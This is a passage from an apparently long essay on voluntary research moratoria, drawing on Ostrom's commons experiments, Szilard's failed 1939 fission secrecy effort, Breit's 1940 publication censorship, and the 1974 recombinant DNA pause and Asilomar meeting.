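This is 1,296 at 36 tokens and 512 at 64, so selfish players would get about 40% of the possible gain. Players who could not communicate did even worse, at least at first, because they put in more than 64 tokens.

After ten such rounds, some groups could talk face to face before each decision. Nobody could enforce a promise, and the players learned only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who had cheated. Players still often agreed on a limit and kept to it, although standard theory predicted that talking would change nothing. When the total came out too high, they scolded the unknown culprit. Mestelman et al. (2014), looking back at these experiments, reported that the groups achieved nearly 100% of the possible gain when players had few tokens but only about 60% when they had many. One likely reason is that a cheat with more tokens can do more damage.

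Other groups could not talk, but a player could pay a fee to fine another. Players imposed fines far more than theory predicted, mostly on those who had overused the resource, though a few people who had been fined seem to have retaliated against cooperative players. The fines reduced overuse but cost so much that the groups ended up with substantially less than before. Groups that could talk and then chose to adopt fines did best, with 90% of the possible gain after subtracting the few fines they imposed. Some of that success may have come from groups that chose fines being more cooperative to begin with.

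Who makes the rule also seems to matter. In her lecture, Ostrom describes an experiment in ten Colombian villages in which people who depended on local forests decided how much time to spend harvesting. In five villages, they could talk with each other. In the other five, the experimenters announced a limit that would have been best for the group, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a private penalty for exceeding it. The villagers under the official limit took more than those who had only talked. The comparison is realistic because weak inspection is common in poor rural areas. It doesn't show that a well-enforced outside rule would fail.

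Studies of real resources reach similar conclusions. Ostrom and others compared 229 irrigation systems in Nepal and found that those run by farmers tended to produce more rice, share water more equally and stay in better repair than those run by the government. Across 178 groups of forest users, those that monitored more had denser forests, whether or not they were formally organised. By contrast, an analysis of 163 forests found no difference in density between the 76 that governments had designated as protected and the other 87. How well rules work may also depend on users' values. According to *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, groups had the healthiest forests when they had both formal rules and values that favoured cooperation, and did less well with only one of the two.

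### Conditional cooperators and free riders

Promises can work without penalties partly because many people will restrain themselves if others do. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured how many. They put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, including the one who gave it. If *g*ᵢ is what member *i* gives, that member's payoff is

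20 − *g*ᵢ + 0.4(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + *g*₄).

If everyone gives everything, each gets 32. If one member gives nothing while the rest give everything, that member gets 44 and the others get 24. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each token given leaves the giver 0.6 worse off, whatever the others do.

The students stated how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20, and any of these answers could count for real money. Since they played only once, nobody had a reputation to protect. Half of them (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more if the others gave more. Another 13 (30%) were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. Six students matched the others up to about half the endowment and then gave less, and three fitted no clear pattern. When Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) repeated the measurement, 55% were conditional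 cooperators and 23% were free riders.

In experiments with many rounds, contributions usually start fairly high and then decline. Fischbacher and colleagues suggested that their two main types could explain this. Suppose a group consists of one free rider and three members who each give exactly what the other three gave on average in the previous round. The three begin by giving 20 tokens each. In the second round each gives 13.3, because the free rider has pulled the average down, then 8.9, and by the sixth round only 2.6, even though none of them wanted to exploit anyone. Real conditional cooperators' contributions would probably fall faster, since most of the students gave slightly less than the others' average, and only four of the 44 matched it exactly.

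The downward spiral is an inference, because the students in Zurich never saw each other's contributions. *One bad apple?* tested the effect of a group's composition directly, by assessing how selfish each participant was before assigning people to groups. Groups with more selfish members achieved less.

Some evidence suggests that these games measure a trait that matters outside the laboratory. In a similar experiment with fishers on a Brazilian lake, which Ostrom also describes, 87% contributed something in the first round. Those who contributed more tended to use nets with wider mesh, which let young fish escape and breed.

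### Where a secret differs from a pasture

An extra cow eats a little grass, which grows back, so the village can fine the owner lightly this summer and watch him more closely the next. It can also try a rule, find that it doesn't work and change it, as the long-lived communities did many times. A secret is a weakest-link good, so once one laboratory publishes a result, the others can no longer protect it.

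A larger group is less affected by one free rider when members contribute to a shared fund, but it is more likely to lose a secret. In a group of one free rider and nine perfect matchers, the average contribution falls slowly, and after five rounds the nine are still giving 11 tokens, down from 20. If one laboratory in ten publishes, the secret is out immediately, and the other nine lose as much as they would have in a group of four. A larger group is also more likely to include a free rider, as in the unilateralist's curse. If 30% of those who might hold a secret were free riders, as in Zurich, a random group of four would have a 24% chance of including none, and a group of ten would have a 3% chance. Students playing anonymously for about $20 are a poor guide to how laboratories behave, but the calculation shows why a majority of conditional cooperators, which is often enough to keep a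 fishery going, offers little protection to a secret.

Graduated sanctions lose most of their use for the same reason. They suit a commons because a first offence does little harm and may come from a mistake or hardship, so a light penalty keeps the offender in the community. But the first publication of a secret does all the harm. A moratorium could still use graduated sanctions against smaller breaches that come before publication, such as showing a manuscript to someone outside the agreed circle or hinting at a result in a seminar.

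Monitoring applies better to publication moratoria, provided that it detects preparations to publish, because it is too late to help once a paper is out. Törbel monitored its users by counting cows that somebody had to count anyway, and the exchange of manuscripts that Szilard proposed would work in a fairly similar way. A laboratory that reads its rivals' unpublished work to keep up with the field will also notice when one of them stops sending any. Ostrom argues that monitoring lasts in long-lived commons because the monitor benefits personally, and here the reader would get early news of other groups' results.

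Boundaries are harder to copy. Törbel could refuse a newcomer because its pasture was in one place and the villagers controlled access. Nobody controls access to a fact about nature, so a moratorium can't keep out independent discoverers. The nearest thing to a boundary would be control over something every discoverer needs, such as a rare material or an expensive machine, but laboratories that agree among themselves seldom have that. The Swiss evidence is also discouraging for rival laboratories, because the rare cases of overuse included pastures that several villages shared without common rules.

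The villagers also had a much stronger private interest in restraint. Their living depended on the pasture, so those who gave up a cow would themselves have gone hungry if the grass had failed. A laboratory that withholds its results mostly protects people outside the group, so a moratorium has to offer its members some other benefit.

A group that is withholding publication could share its unpublished manuscripts with laboratories that also stay silent and cut off those that refuse. Ostrom classes knowledge as a public good, because it is hard to exclude anyone from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Knowledge that circulates only within a closed group is closer to what she calls a toll good, like a theatre or a private club, because members can keep others out. The threat of being cut off is strongest against a laboratory that is behind and needs the others' data, while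 one that already has the result loses little. Each laboratory that joins to see the manuscripts also adds people who could leak the secret.

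## Fission research: a refusal in 1939 and a working censorship in 1940

Since 1935, Leo Szilard had wanted physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries to share dangerous nuclear results only with each other. He suggested this that year to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. Weart recounts that leading British physicists were unenthusiastic about the idea. They thought his proposed chain reaction was unworkable, which it was at the time, and his interest in patents made them suspect that he wanted money.

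In a chain reaction, a neutron breaks up a nucleus, which releases more neutrons that break up more nuclei. In January 1939 Szilard, by then in the United States, heard that the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had split uranium with neutrons. If each split, or fission, releases *ν* neutrons on average, and a fraction *f* of them cause another fission, the reaction grows when

*ν* × *f* > 1.

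Nobody yet knew *ν*. Szilard wanted physicists to keep it secret if it turned out to be large enough for a bomb.

Szilard first had to persuade Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi meant that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, with a chance of about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if it means they might die of it.

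### A proposal that came late

Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who seemed the other physicist most likely to look for the neutrons. The two had corresponded before, and Joliot (1937) had offered Szilard the use of a new high-voltage tube for an experiment. In his letter of 2 February 1939, Szilard explained that fission might release neutrons, that this might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing on the subject. But he made no definite request. He wrote that the New York physicists had reached no conclusion and that he would cable if they did.

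Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, asking for help for another Italian refugee. He mentioned that he was working on fission and supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was too, though only Columbia was doing an experiment similar to the French one. He did not mention secrecy. So the French had a tentative personal letter from a man with no university post, and another from a Nobel laureate that gave them good reason to expect Columbia to publish.

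After weeks without a cable, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski concluded that the New York physicists had probably dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in the British journal *Nature* that fission does release neutrons. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, write that the French disregarded Szilard's plea for censorship, but his letter had only warned them that a plea might follow. At that point the French had not joined or refused any agreement, so they were neither defectors nor holdouts.

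At Columbia, Szilard and Walter Zinn also detected the neutrons, on 3 March. On 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. A few days later, Szilard and another Hungarian émigré, Edward Teller, argued for secrecy at a meeting with Fermi in Washington. Fermi accepted the majority's view and arranged for the journal to delay the papers. Then they learned of the French note in *Nature*.

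Szilard and his friends did not make a definite proposal until 31 March, when they sent Halban a telegram signed by his close friend Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré. They told Halban that the Columbia authors were holding back their papers and asked whether Joliot would do the same. They also set out the plan for dated submissions and shared manuscripts, with printing delayed until it was certain that no harm would follow.

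Other laboratories agreed quickly. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Merle Tuve's group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, joined the effort. Niels Bohr, visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that secrecy would work but drafted a letter asking his institute to wait. But their willingness had limits. Eugene Wigner, another of Szilard's Hungarian friends, warned Paul Dirac in Britain that American scientists could lose out if they withheld their work while others published.

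Joliot's team replied around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had just learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about neutrons seen by Tuve's group. Szilard answered at once that these were delayed neutrons, which the fragments of a nucleus give off seconds after fission, and that he considered news of them harmless. He added that Tuve's group had promised to cooperate, and asked again whether Joliot would wait. Joliot cabled that his opinion was "to publish now". On 7 April his team sent *Nature* an estimate of *ν*, which the journal printed on 22 April.

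### Why Paris refused

Weart reconstructed the team's reasons largely from its members' later recollections. Joliot believed strongly in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. His team thought a bomb was remote because physicists then imagined one containing tons of natural uranium, and nobody had seriously considered separating enough uranium-235, the rare form that fissions most easily. Industrial power seemed much closer, and the team feared losing funding for it if rivals published first.

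The Paris group doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, partly because, as far as it knew, only two Central European refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind it. Weart thinks the group might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it. The lack of such a letter was perhaps the easiest mistake to avoid. Bohr had agreed to go along with the plan and Fermi was already holding back a paper, but neither told the Paris group.

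The news reports probably did harm in two ways. The report of 24 February raised the possibility of an explosive chain reaction, so the secret seemed to be out already. A second report, on 16 March, wrongly described the French discovery as confirming what Tuve's group had found. Weart thinks the French very likely saw this report. If so, they were being asked to stay silent just as an American agency was crediting their result to Americans.

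Their last objection would have applied even if every laboratory had kept its word. They thought that copies of papers circulating in four countries were likely to reach Germany and the Soviet Union, and that scientists there surely understood the importance of chain reactions already. Fermi and Bohr also doubted that secrecy would work.

The US government's own account of the bomb project, released in August 1945, gives a simpler explanation. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth wrote that Joliot refused "apparently" because of one letter to the *Physical Review*, submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Smyth may have meant the report of delayed neutrons, which Tuve's group had also published in that journal, and his explanation resembles the reason in the first French cable. It makes the failure look like an accident of timing, but that can hardly have been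 the whole reason, because Szilard dealt with the objection about delayed neutrons within a day or so and Joliot still refused.

Joliot explained his refusal in a letter to Szilard on 19 April. He wrote that he was among the first to understand the case for delay. His only reasons for refusing, he said, were that laboratories Szilard had not contacted were also working on fission, and that journals and newspapers had already explained how much energy it could release. He supported an agreement in principle, but thought it could work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question.

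If Joliot was sincere, he was playing an assurance game. He did not mention credit or funding, but he would have had little reason to admit such motives to a competitor. His later behaviour does not show whether he was sincere either. French physicists stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but by then the danger was greater, and his team depended less on publications to attract support because it was working with the French government.

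### Szilard's case for silence without Paris

Fermi had wanted to give up on secrecy even before Joliot refused. When he heard of the note in *Nature* in March, he argued that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that the French had shown only that neutrons come out, and had not yet published how many. He thought that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot "would have to come around", because they would know his results and he would not know theirs.

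The threat was that Columbia would keep reading French papers while withholding its own results from Paris. This had some force because the two teams relied on each other's work. In an interview published by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Kowarski called their prewar relationship "a kind of collaboration by publication". But in the spring of 1939 the Paris team was at least level with Columbia. It had found the neutrons independently and had its own estimate of *ν* by 7 April. Losing access to Columbia's results would have hurt Joliot only later, and in the meantime he could have published and taken the credit.

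So Szilard was probably wrong to think that silence would soon persuade Joliot, and silence could not have stopped the paper of 22 April. But he had a good reason to stay silent without Joliot, because Columbia could still keep its next discoveries secret. Within about a year, its physicists had a measurement that would have been much more useful to Germany than anything either team published in 1939.

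Fermi was unconvinced and regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but he reluctantly agreed to let George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, decide. Others at Columbia told Pegram that restricting publication was futile and breached scientific custom. Joliot's cable strengthened their case, since a laboratory had reason to stay silent only if it was confident enough that the others would too. After some weeks, Pegram decided that Columbia should publish, and the *Physical Review* printed Columbia's papers on 15 April.

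Pegram later told Szilard that he had relied partly on a report from Rabi. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew Columbia's results, and concluded that the news had already spread. In fact Szilard had told Goldhaber himself, and Goldhaber had promised to keep the secret, so Pegram was wrong to treat this as evidence of a leak. According to Weart, Pegram was also unaware of how much support Szilard and his friends had gathered elsewhere. They had organised the plan through private letters and telegrams, and Pegram had to decide whether it would go ahead without knowing how close it was to success.

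In a draft memoir, *America 1938 through November 1940* (1967), Szilard wrote that his attempt at a moratorium collapsed when Joliot published and declined to cooperate. His longer recollections give Fermi and Pegram a larger part in the failure. A single refusal was enough in 1939 partly because Fermi, the physicist with the most authority at Columbia, had never believed in the agreement, and Pegram, the administrator who made the decision, misunderstood the situation.

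### What followed the paper of 22 April

The French estimated that each fission releases between three and four neutrons, while Columbia estimated about two. The true figure is about 2.5. For a chain reaction to grow, more than half of the neutrons must cause another fission if each fission releases two, but less than a third is enough if it releases 3.5. The French overestimate therefore made a chain reaction look easier than it is, and their paper convinced many physicists that one was a real possibility.

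German scientists reacted within days. Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk at Göttingen about a "uranium burner" that would produce energy, and his superior, Georg Joos, wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education. At a conference the ministry held on 29 April, participants decided to obtain all the uranium in Germany. On 24 April, the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth had written to the War Office in Berlin about a possible explosive. Badash and colleagues trace both initiatives to the French paper. By summer the German army had its own office for nuclear research.

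The same paper prompted George Thomson of Imperial College London to warn the British government. On 26 April a minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to secure as much Belgian uranium as they could. The Belgian mining company had only small stocks, but its president agreed to report any unusual interest in uranium. Weart says the French work may also have prompted Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences about uranium.

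These reactions show that publication affected when governments heard about fission, but not that silence would have kept them ignorant for long. Columbia's papers, which also reported neutrons, had appeared a week before the French estimate. Soviet physicists could make the measurement themselves, and *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* credits Georgy Flerov and Lev Rusinov with doing so. German chemists had discovered fission, and in June 1939 Siegfried Flügge, a physicist in Berlin, published an article explaining that a large enough mass of uranium could release its energy in an extremely violent explosion. Joliot's demand that an agreement cover every capable laboratory was therefore reasonable, but no agreement Szilard could have offered would have met it, because he wanted to keep the results from laboratories in Germany.

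Physicists who worried about secrecy could also misjudge what was safe to publish. In June 1939 Rudolf Peierls, in Birmingham, England, hesitated to publish a paper on critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. He went ahead after concluding that ordinary uranium would almost certainly not work in a bomb and that nobody was likely to separate enough uranium-235. By the following spring he and Otto Frisch had calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for one.

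In July, Szilard wrote to Joliot that nobody had yet raised the "really dangerous questions". He suggested that physicists could perhaps stop certain kinds of publication later and form "a sort of second line of defense".

### The results held back in 1940

Fission papers became scarcer in France, Britain and Germany once the war began, but American journals continued publishing them almost as before. Szilard hoped that a new government committee on uranium, under Lyman Briggs, would impose some secrecy. He told Briggs that physicists who had not yet made their names should not have to give up publication without compensation, and proposed a special fund to supplement their salaries. The committee did nothing about it. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

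Szilard was already withholding his own work. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a paper with detailed calculations for a uranium-carbon reactor and asked Tate to delay printing it. To put pressure on the government, he planned to publish the paper unless officials asked him not to and took some action on uranium, and he enlisted Albert Einstein to warn them of this. In late April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof.

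That spring Anderson and Fermi measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it absorbs hardly any. This mattered because a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to split uranium, without absorbing many of them. When Szilard proposed keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. This time Pegram took Szilard's side and asked Fermi not to publish.

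Later in 1940, the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made the same measurement and wrongly concluded, in a report dated January 1941, that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough. Had Fermi published, they could have checked their figure against his correct one. Weart claims only that publication could "conceivably" have changed the course of the war, and this caution seems right, because a working reactor would still have left them a long way from a bomb. But the episode shows that withholding a result can seriously set back a rival by leaving its mistake uncorrected.

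In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper on getting atomic energy from uranium-238, the common form of uranium. Turner predicted that uranium-238 would absorb neutrons in a reactor and turn, in several steps, into a new element that could itself undergo fission. That element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way. No official body was yet doing this, but Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay his paper.

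Szilard could stop only the papers he knew about. On 15 June the journal printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had produced neptunium, the element just before plutonium in Turner's sequence. Physicists as far away as Britain protested its publication.

### Breit's committee

By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed a committee to control publication. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and made the proposal in a division of its National Research Council, where he served. Breit later recalled that some members were sceptical (Weart 1975, *Gregory Breit*, summary of a telephone interview). The council nevertheless set up a general committee for all fields of possible military interest, and Breit became chairman of its subcommittee on fission. He described the subcommittee's subject as isotopes (different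 forms of the same element) to avoid mentioning uranium.

Breit wrote to the editors of scientific journals and asked them to send him any fission paper they had doubts about. He usually mailed copies to the other members of his subcommittee, who included Wigner, Briggs and Pegram, and then told the editor whether to print it. The subcommittee released papers it considered harmless and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks, he and his colleagues controlled what American journals published about fission.

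Much of the 1940 system came from Szilard's 1939 plan, including the exchange of manuscripts and the use of journals to record priority. Some of the people were also the same. Long conversations with Szilard and Wigner had made Breit concerned about secrecy, but he left Szilard out of the group he consulted because of prejudice against Szilard. The French had distrusted the 1939 plan partly because refugees proposed it. The similar plan in 1940 came from a committee of the leading U.S. scientific academy, and editors accepted it with little objection.

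The war had made physicists more willing to cooperate. Breit sent his letters as the German army was defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, replied that he would have opposed the procedure six months earlier, but the country was now "essentially on a war basis". In terms of the earlier games, many physicists now feared the danger more than they valued the credit. Pegram's decision about carbon suggests that attitudes were already changing before the committee began work.

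But the war alone did not stop the Berkeley letter, which appeared nine months after fighting began. Its authors saw no danger in it, so an appeal to conscience would not have helped. A sympathetic editor was not enough either, because Tate had known about Szilard's concerns since 1939 and still printed the letter. A journal editor could screen papers for the whole field only with the help of specialists who could recognise a dangerous result when its authors did not, and Breit's subcommittee supplied them. Breit's system also let an editor hold a doubtful paper until the subcommittee had read it, whereas in 1939 a paper appeared unless its author asked for a delay.

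The compensation was modest and came late. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes correspondence from March 1946 in which Tate listed 18 papers and letters that authors had voluntarily withheld. Two of them, submitted by Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues in January and March 1941, reported the discovery of plutonium. They appeared in April 1946. Seaborg and McMillan still won a Nobel Prize in 1951 for their work. The losing teams that Hill and Stein studied also had dated results, but a rival's paper had already appeared. Breit's system protected priority better because it also held back competing American papers.

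The censorship had no clear rule for when it should end, however. Tate consulted the president of the American Physical Society, who referred him to Richard Tolman, a physicist who had helped plan the release of wartime secrets. Tolman answered that authors and editors had no legal duty to consult anyone before publishing, but warned that a paper might conflict with the Espionage Act. By the time Tate asked him, it was probably too late to stop the shorter papers from going to press.

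### What the missing papers gave away

A reader can notice when a field stops publishing. Later in 1939, American physicists noticed that German papers on fission seemed to be disappearing, and in April 1940 Szilard mentioned this apparent secrecy in a new appeal to Joliot to reconsider publication. Szilard had also relied on indirect evidence in January 1939, when he concluded from the telegram opened by mistake at Columbia that Joliot was working on fission. He was right about Joliot's interests, but Weart found that the telegram probably concerned something else, because Joliot had not yet begun his fission experiments.

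The German silence was partial. A fission bibliography reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books (2015), an American bookseller, lists papers in German journals from 1941 and 1943. A rival that infers a secret programme from an apparent silence may therefore be responding to one that is smaller than it seems or does not exist.

Flerov drew the best-known inference of this kind. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. JF Ptak Science Books points out that the discovery should have interested hundreds of nuclear physicists, but no American published a response. The American physicist Herbert York later thought this silence helped convince the Soviets that the United States had a large secret project.

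In 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had vanished from recent foreign journals. According to *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short profile from Scientific Russia, he concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons in secret. He wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to resume its research and build a bomb. The authorities recalled him from the front in 1943.

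Flerov's letter was probably not decisive. V.A. Maslov, another Soviet scientist, had already urged military work on atomic energy in February 1941, in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*. Soviet spies also reported on British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded that June, and according to Högselius and Klüppelberg in *Bomb geographies*, these reports increased the Kremlin's interest in its nuclear scientists. The missing papers could reveal that a project existed, but spies could also find out what it was doing.

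The American censorship was public knowledge. TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* now had so little new research to print that it appeared once a month instead of twice. Because the censorship committee covered many fields, it was harder to tell which subject mattered most, but a physicist who followed fission closely, like Flerov, could still notice the missing papers. He could infer from the silence that Americans were working on a weapon, but not technical details such as how few neutrons carbon absorbs or that plutonium undergoes fission.

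### Whether the second scheme could have survived a refusal

No American laboratory seems to have openly refused to cooperate with Breit's system. Smyth congratulated the country's scientists on their "complete cooperation" and stressed that the arrangement was voluntary. He was writing an official account and had good reason to praise them, but the withheld papers support what he wrote. The voluntary system also had to work on its own only briefly, because war research soon absorbed most American physicists and very few papers reached the committee after that.

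The Berkeley letter of June 1940 came closest to testing the 1940 censorship. Like the French note of March 1939, it reported an important first step while further results remained unpublished. Fermi had concluded after the French note that there was nothing left to protect, but the physicists did not treat the Berkeley letter as the end of the agreement. They protested and tightened their control, and the discovery of plutonium stayed out of the journals for the rest of the war. They were reacting to a mistake, though, and a laboratory that insisted on publishing might have caused more resentment and led others to do the same.

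A single author would have had trouble defeating the system. An editor could hold a paper over its author's objection, and a rival American group could not easily publish first. Breit had no legal power to stop the author from going to a newspaper or a foreign journal. But in the summer of 1940, an American physicist who did so would have risked helping Germany, and colleagues who had agreed to stay silent would have known. The war made the consequences of refusing much more serious than they had been for Joliot.

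No American committee could have stopped a foreign laboratory from publishing its own discoveries. But Breit needed only American journals to cooperate, whereas Szilard's plan had depended on agreement among four countries. Breit's committee was trying to keep American results from Germany, and it could still do that while German and Soviet scientists published their own. If Joliot had still been publishing in 1940, any American result he reproduced would no longer have been secret, but the Americans could have kept the carbon measurement and Turner's paper secret.

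This protection would have been much weaker if the holdout had been a leading American laboratory. Berkeley's physicists discovered plutonium, and if they had insisted on announcing it, Breit could have kept their papers out of the cooperating journals but not out of the press. A refusal by Tate, as an editor, could have done even more damage, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through his office. Breit would then have had to persuade each author separately, as Szilard had tried to do in 1939.

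## Genetic engineering in 1974 and bird flu in 2012: two research pauses that held

Breit's committee kept results out of American journals but did not stop anyone from experimenting. In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists went further and asked colleagues throughout the world to put off some recombinant DNA experiments until somebody had assessed the dangers. Nobody has identified a laboratory that went ahead. Bird flu researchers began a similar pause in January 2012 and kept to it for a year. Around the same time, US officials tried to keep details of two bird flu papers out of print but gave up after about three months.

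### The letter of July 1974

In 1971, three years before the pause, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join the DNA of a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters to that of a bacterial virus, and to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and then indefinitely postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*.

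Splicing soon became much easier. Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA so that pieces from different organisms stick together. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to join two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. By one account, Cohen made Boyer promise not to mention the work at a conference in June 1973, but Boyer told the audience anyway. The alarmed participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg.

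When Berg met a few colleagues in April 1974, Norton Zinder said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments. In July, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two kinds of work. These were giving antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins to bacteria that did not already have it, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid. They asked researchers only to think carefully before splicing other animal DNA into bacteria, so much of the new field stayed open.

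They set no end date for the pause, which was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. But they also called for an international meeting early the next year, so anyone who stopped work in July 1974 could expect a decision within months.

The eleven signatories included James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and Cohen. Every splicing experiment they cited as a reason for concern had at least one signatory among its authors. So the people who were furthest ahead were asking for a delay that would set them back more than most.

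How many other laboratories could have done the deferred experiments is unclear, but the number was probably small and growing, since Boyer's group had quickly shared its enzyme. Time's *Doomsday* reports that Berg was shocked that some scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of tumour virus experiment he had given up.

### Seven months without a known breach

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause "universally observed". Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, says more cautiously that nobody knows of a violation. The signatories had not proposed any inspections, so a laboratory could have broken the pause undetected.

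These scientists did not always keep such promises. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, worried about sharing some hybrid viruses and withheld them in 1971. Watson responded by listing ways to force him to hand them over. NIH then let Lewis require recipients to sign an agreement, but according to Fredrickson, a number of them did not honor it.

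The 1974 pause may have done better than publication moratoria partly because breaking it offered little reward. A laboratory that breaks a publication moratorium gets credit at once. A laboratory that secretly continued the experiments deferred in 1974 would have had to publish them to get credit, which would have exposed the breach. It could have gained a head start of some months at most.

Like the villagers of Törbel, the researchers also had a personal interest in caution, because an escaped organism would probably have infected laboratory workers first. Cook-Deegan thinks that researchers held back at first mainly because they feared the hazard, and that they later also feared losing public trust.

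Some scientists publicly pledged restraint. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop experiments he had already begun, although he did not accept the request in full. Such pledges are useful in an assurance game. Others protested. After *Nature* accidentally dropped a word when printing the letter, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, complained that it seemed to ban research he had done for years.

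### Asilomar

About 150 scientists, 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. On the second day, one working group proposed an elaborate set of restrictions. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, feared these would end up "crystallizing into legislation". Watson called for the pause to end without such restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in the six months since he helped start the pause.

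Other critics wanted the pause to continue. Science for the People, a group that included molecular biologists, wrote in a letter that the profession could not regulate itself wisely and that work should wait until the public had a say. The meeting did not formally discuss the letter. But on the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that they might be liable for accidents and that the government would want a part in the decision. Fredrickson believes these warnings made the scientists more determined to show they could finish what they had started.

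Berg had to close the meeting by noon on the last day. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, suggested a vote on whether work should resume with safeguards, and an overwhelming majority agreed that "the pause is over". The organisers then put their full statement to a vote. It allowed most experiments under precautions that increased with the estimated risk, and ruled out some for the time being. Only four or five people voted against it, among them Lederberg, Watson and Cohen. Cohen objected that he could not support a text without seeing its wording.

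Watson and Cohen had both signed the 1974 letter, and neither seems to have resumed the deferred work before the meeting. The promised meeting may have helped keep such sceptics in the agreement, because they could argue there for ending the pause instead of breaking it.

Within a day, a new NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. NIH issued full guidelines in 1976, and anyone who took its money had to follow them. Privately funded researchers did not have to comply, but according to Cook-Deegan they generally did. The restrictions stayed largely unchanged until the end of 1978.

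Even a suspected breach could now interrupt a scientist's funding. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School openly called the dangers "imaginary", and an environmental group found that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. He lost the use of his recombinant DNA grants for five months while Harvard and NIH investigated. Both concluded that he had followed the safety rules throughout.

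### A breach in San Francisco

In January 1977 the NIH committee approved a new vector, a piece of DNA that carries a gene into a bacterium. The NIH director still had to certify it before anyone could use it. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, heard of the decision third-hand by telephone and apparently mistook approval for certification. He used the vector to clone the rat insulin gene, and his colleague Peter Seeburg used it to clone the growth hormone gene.

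In October 1977 The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* repeated the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error. Cook-Deegan's later chronology contradicts this. The breach began as a mistake, but Ullrich had known since a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the vector lacked certification. He confirmed on 2 March that he had cloned the gene. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, six weeks after the meeting, when the head of his laboratory had already spoken to NIH's deputy director.

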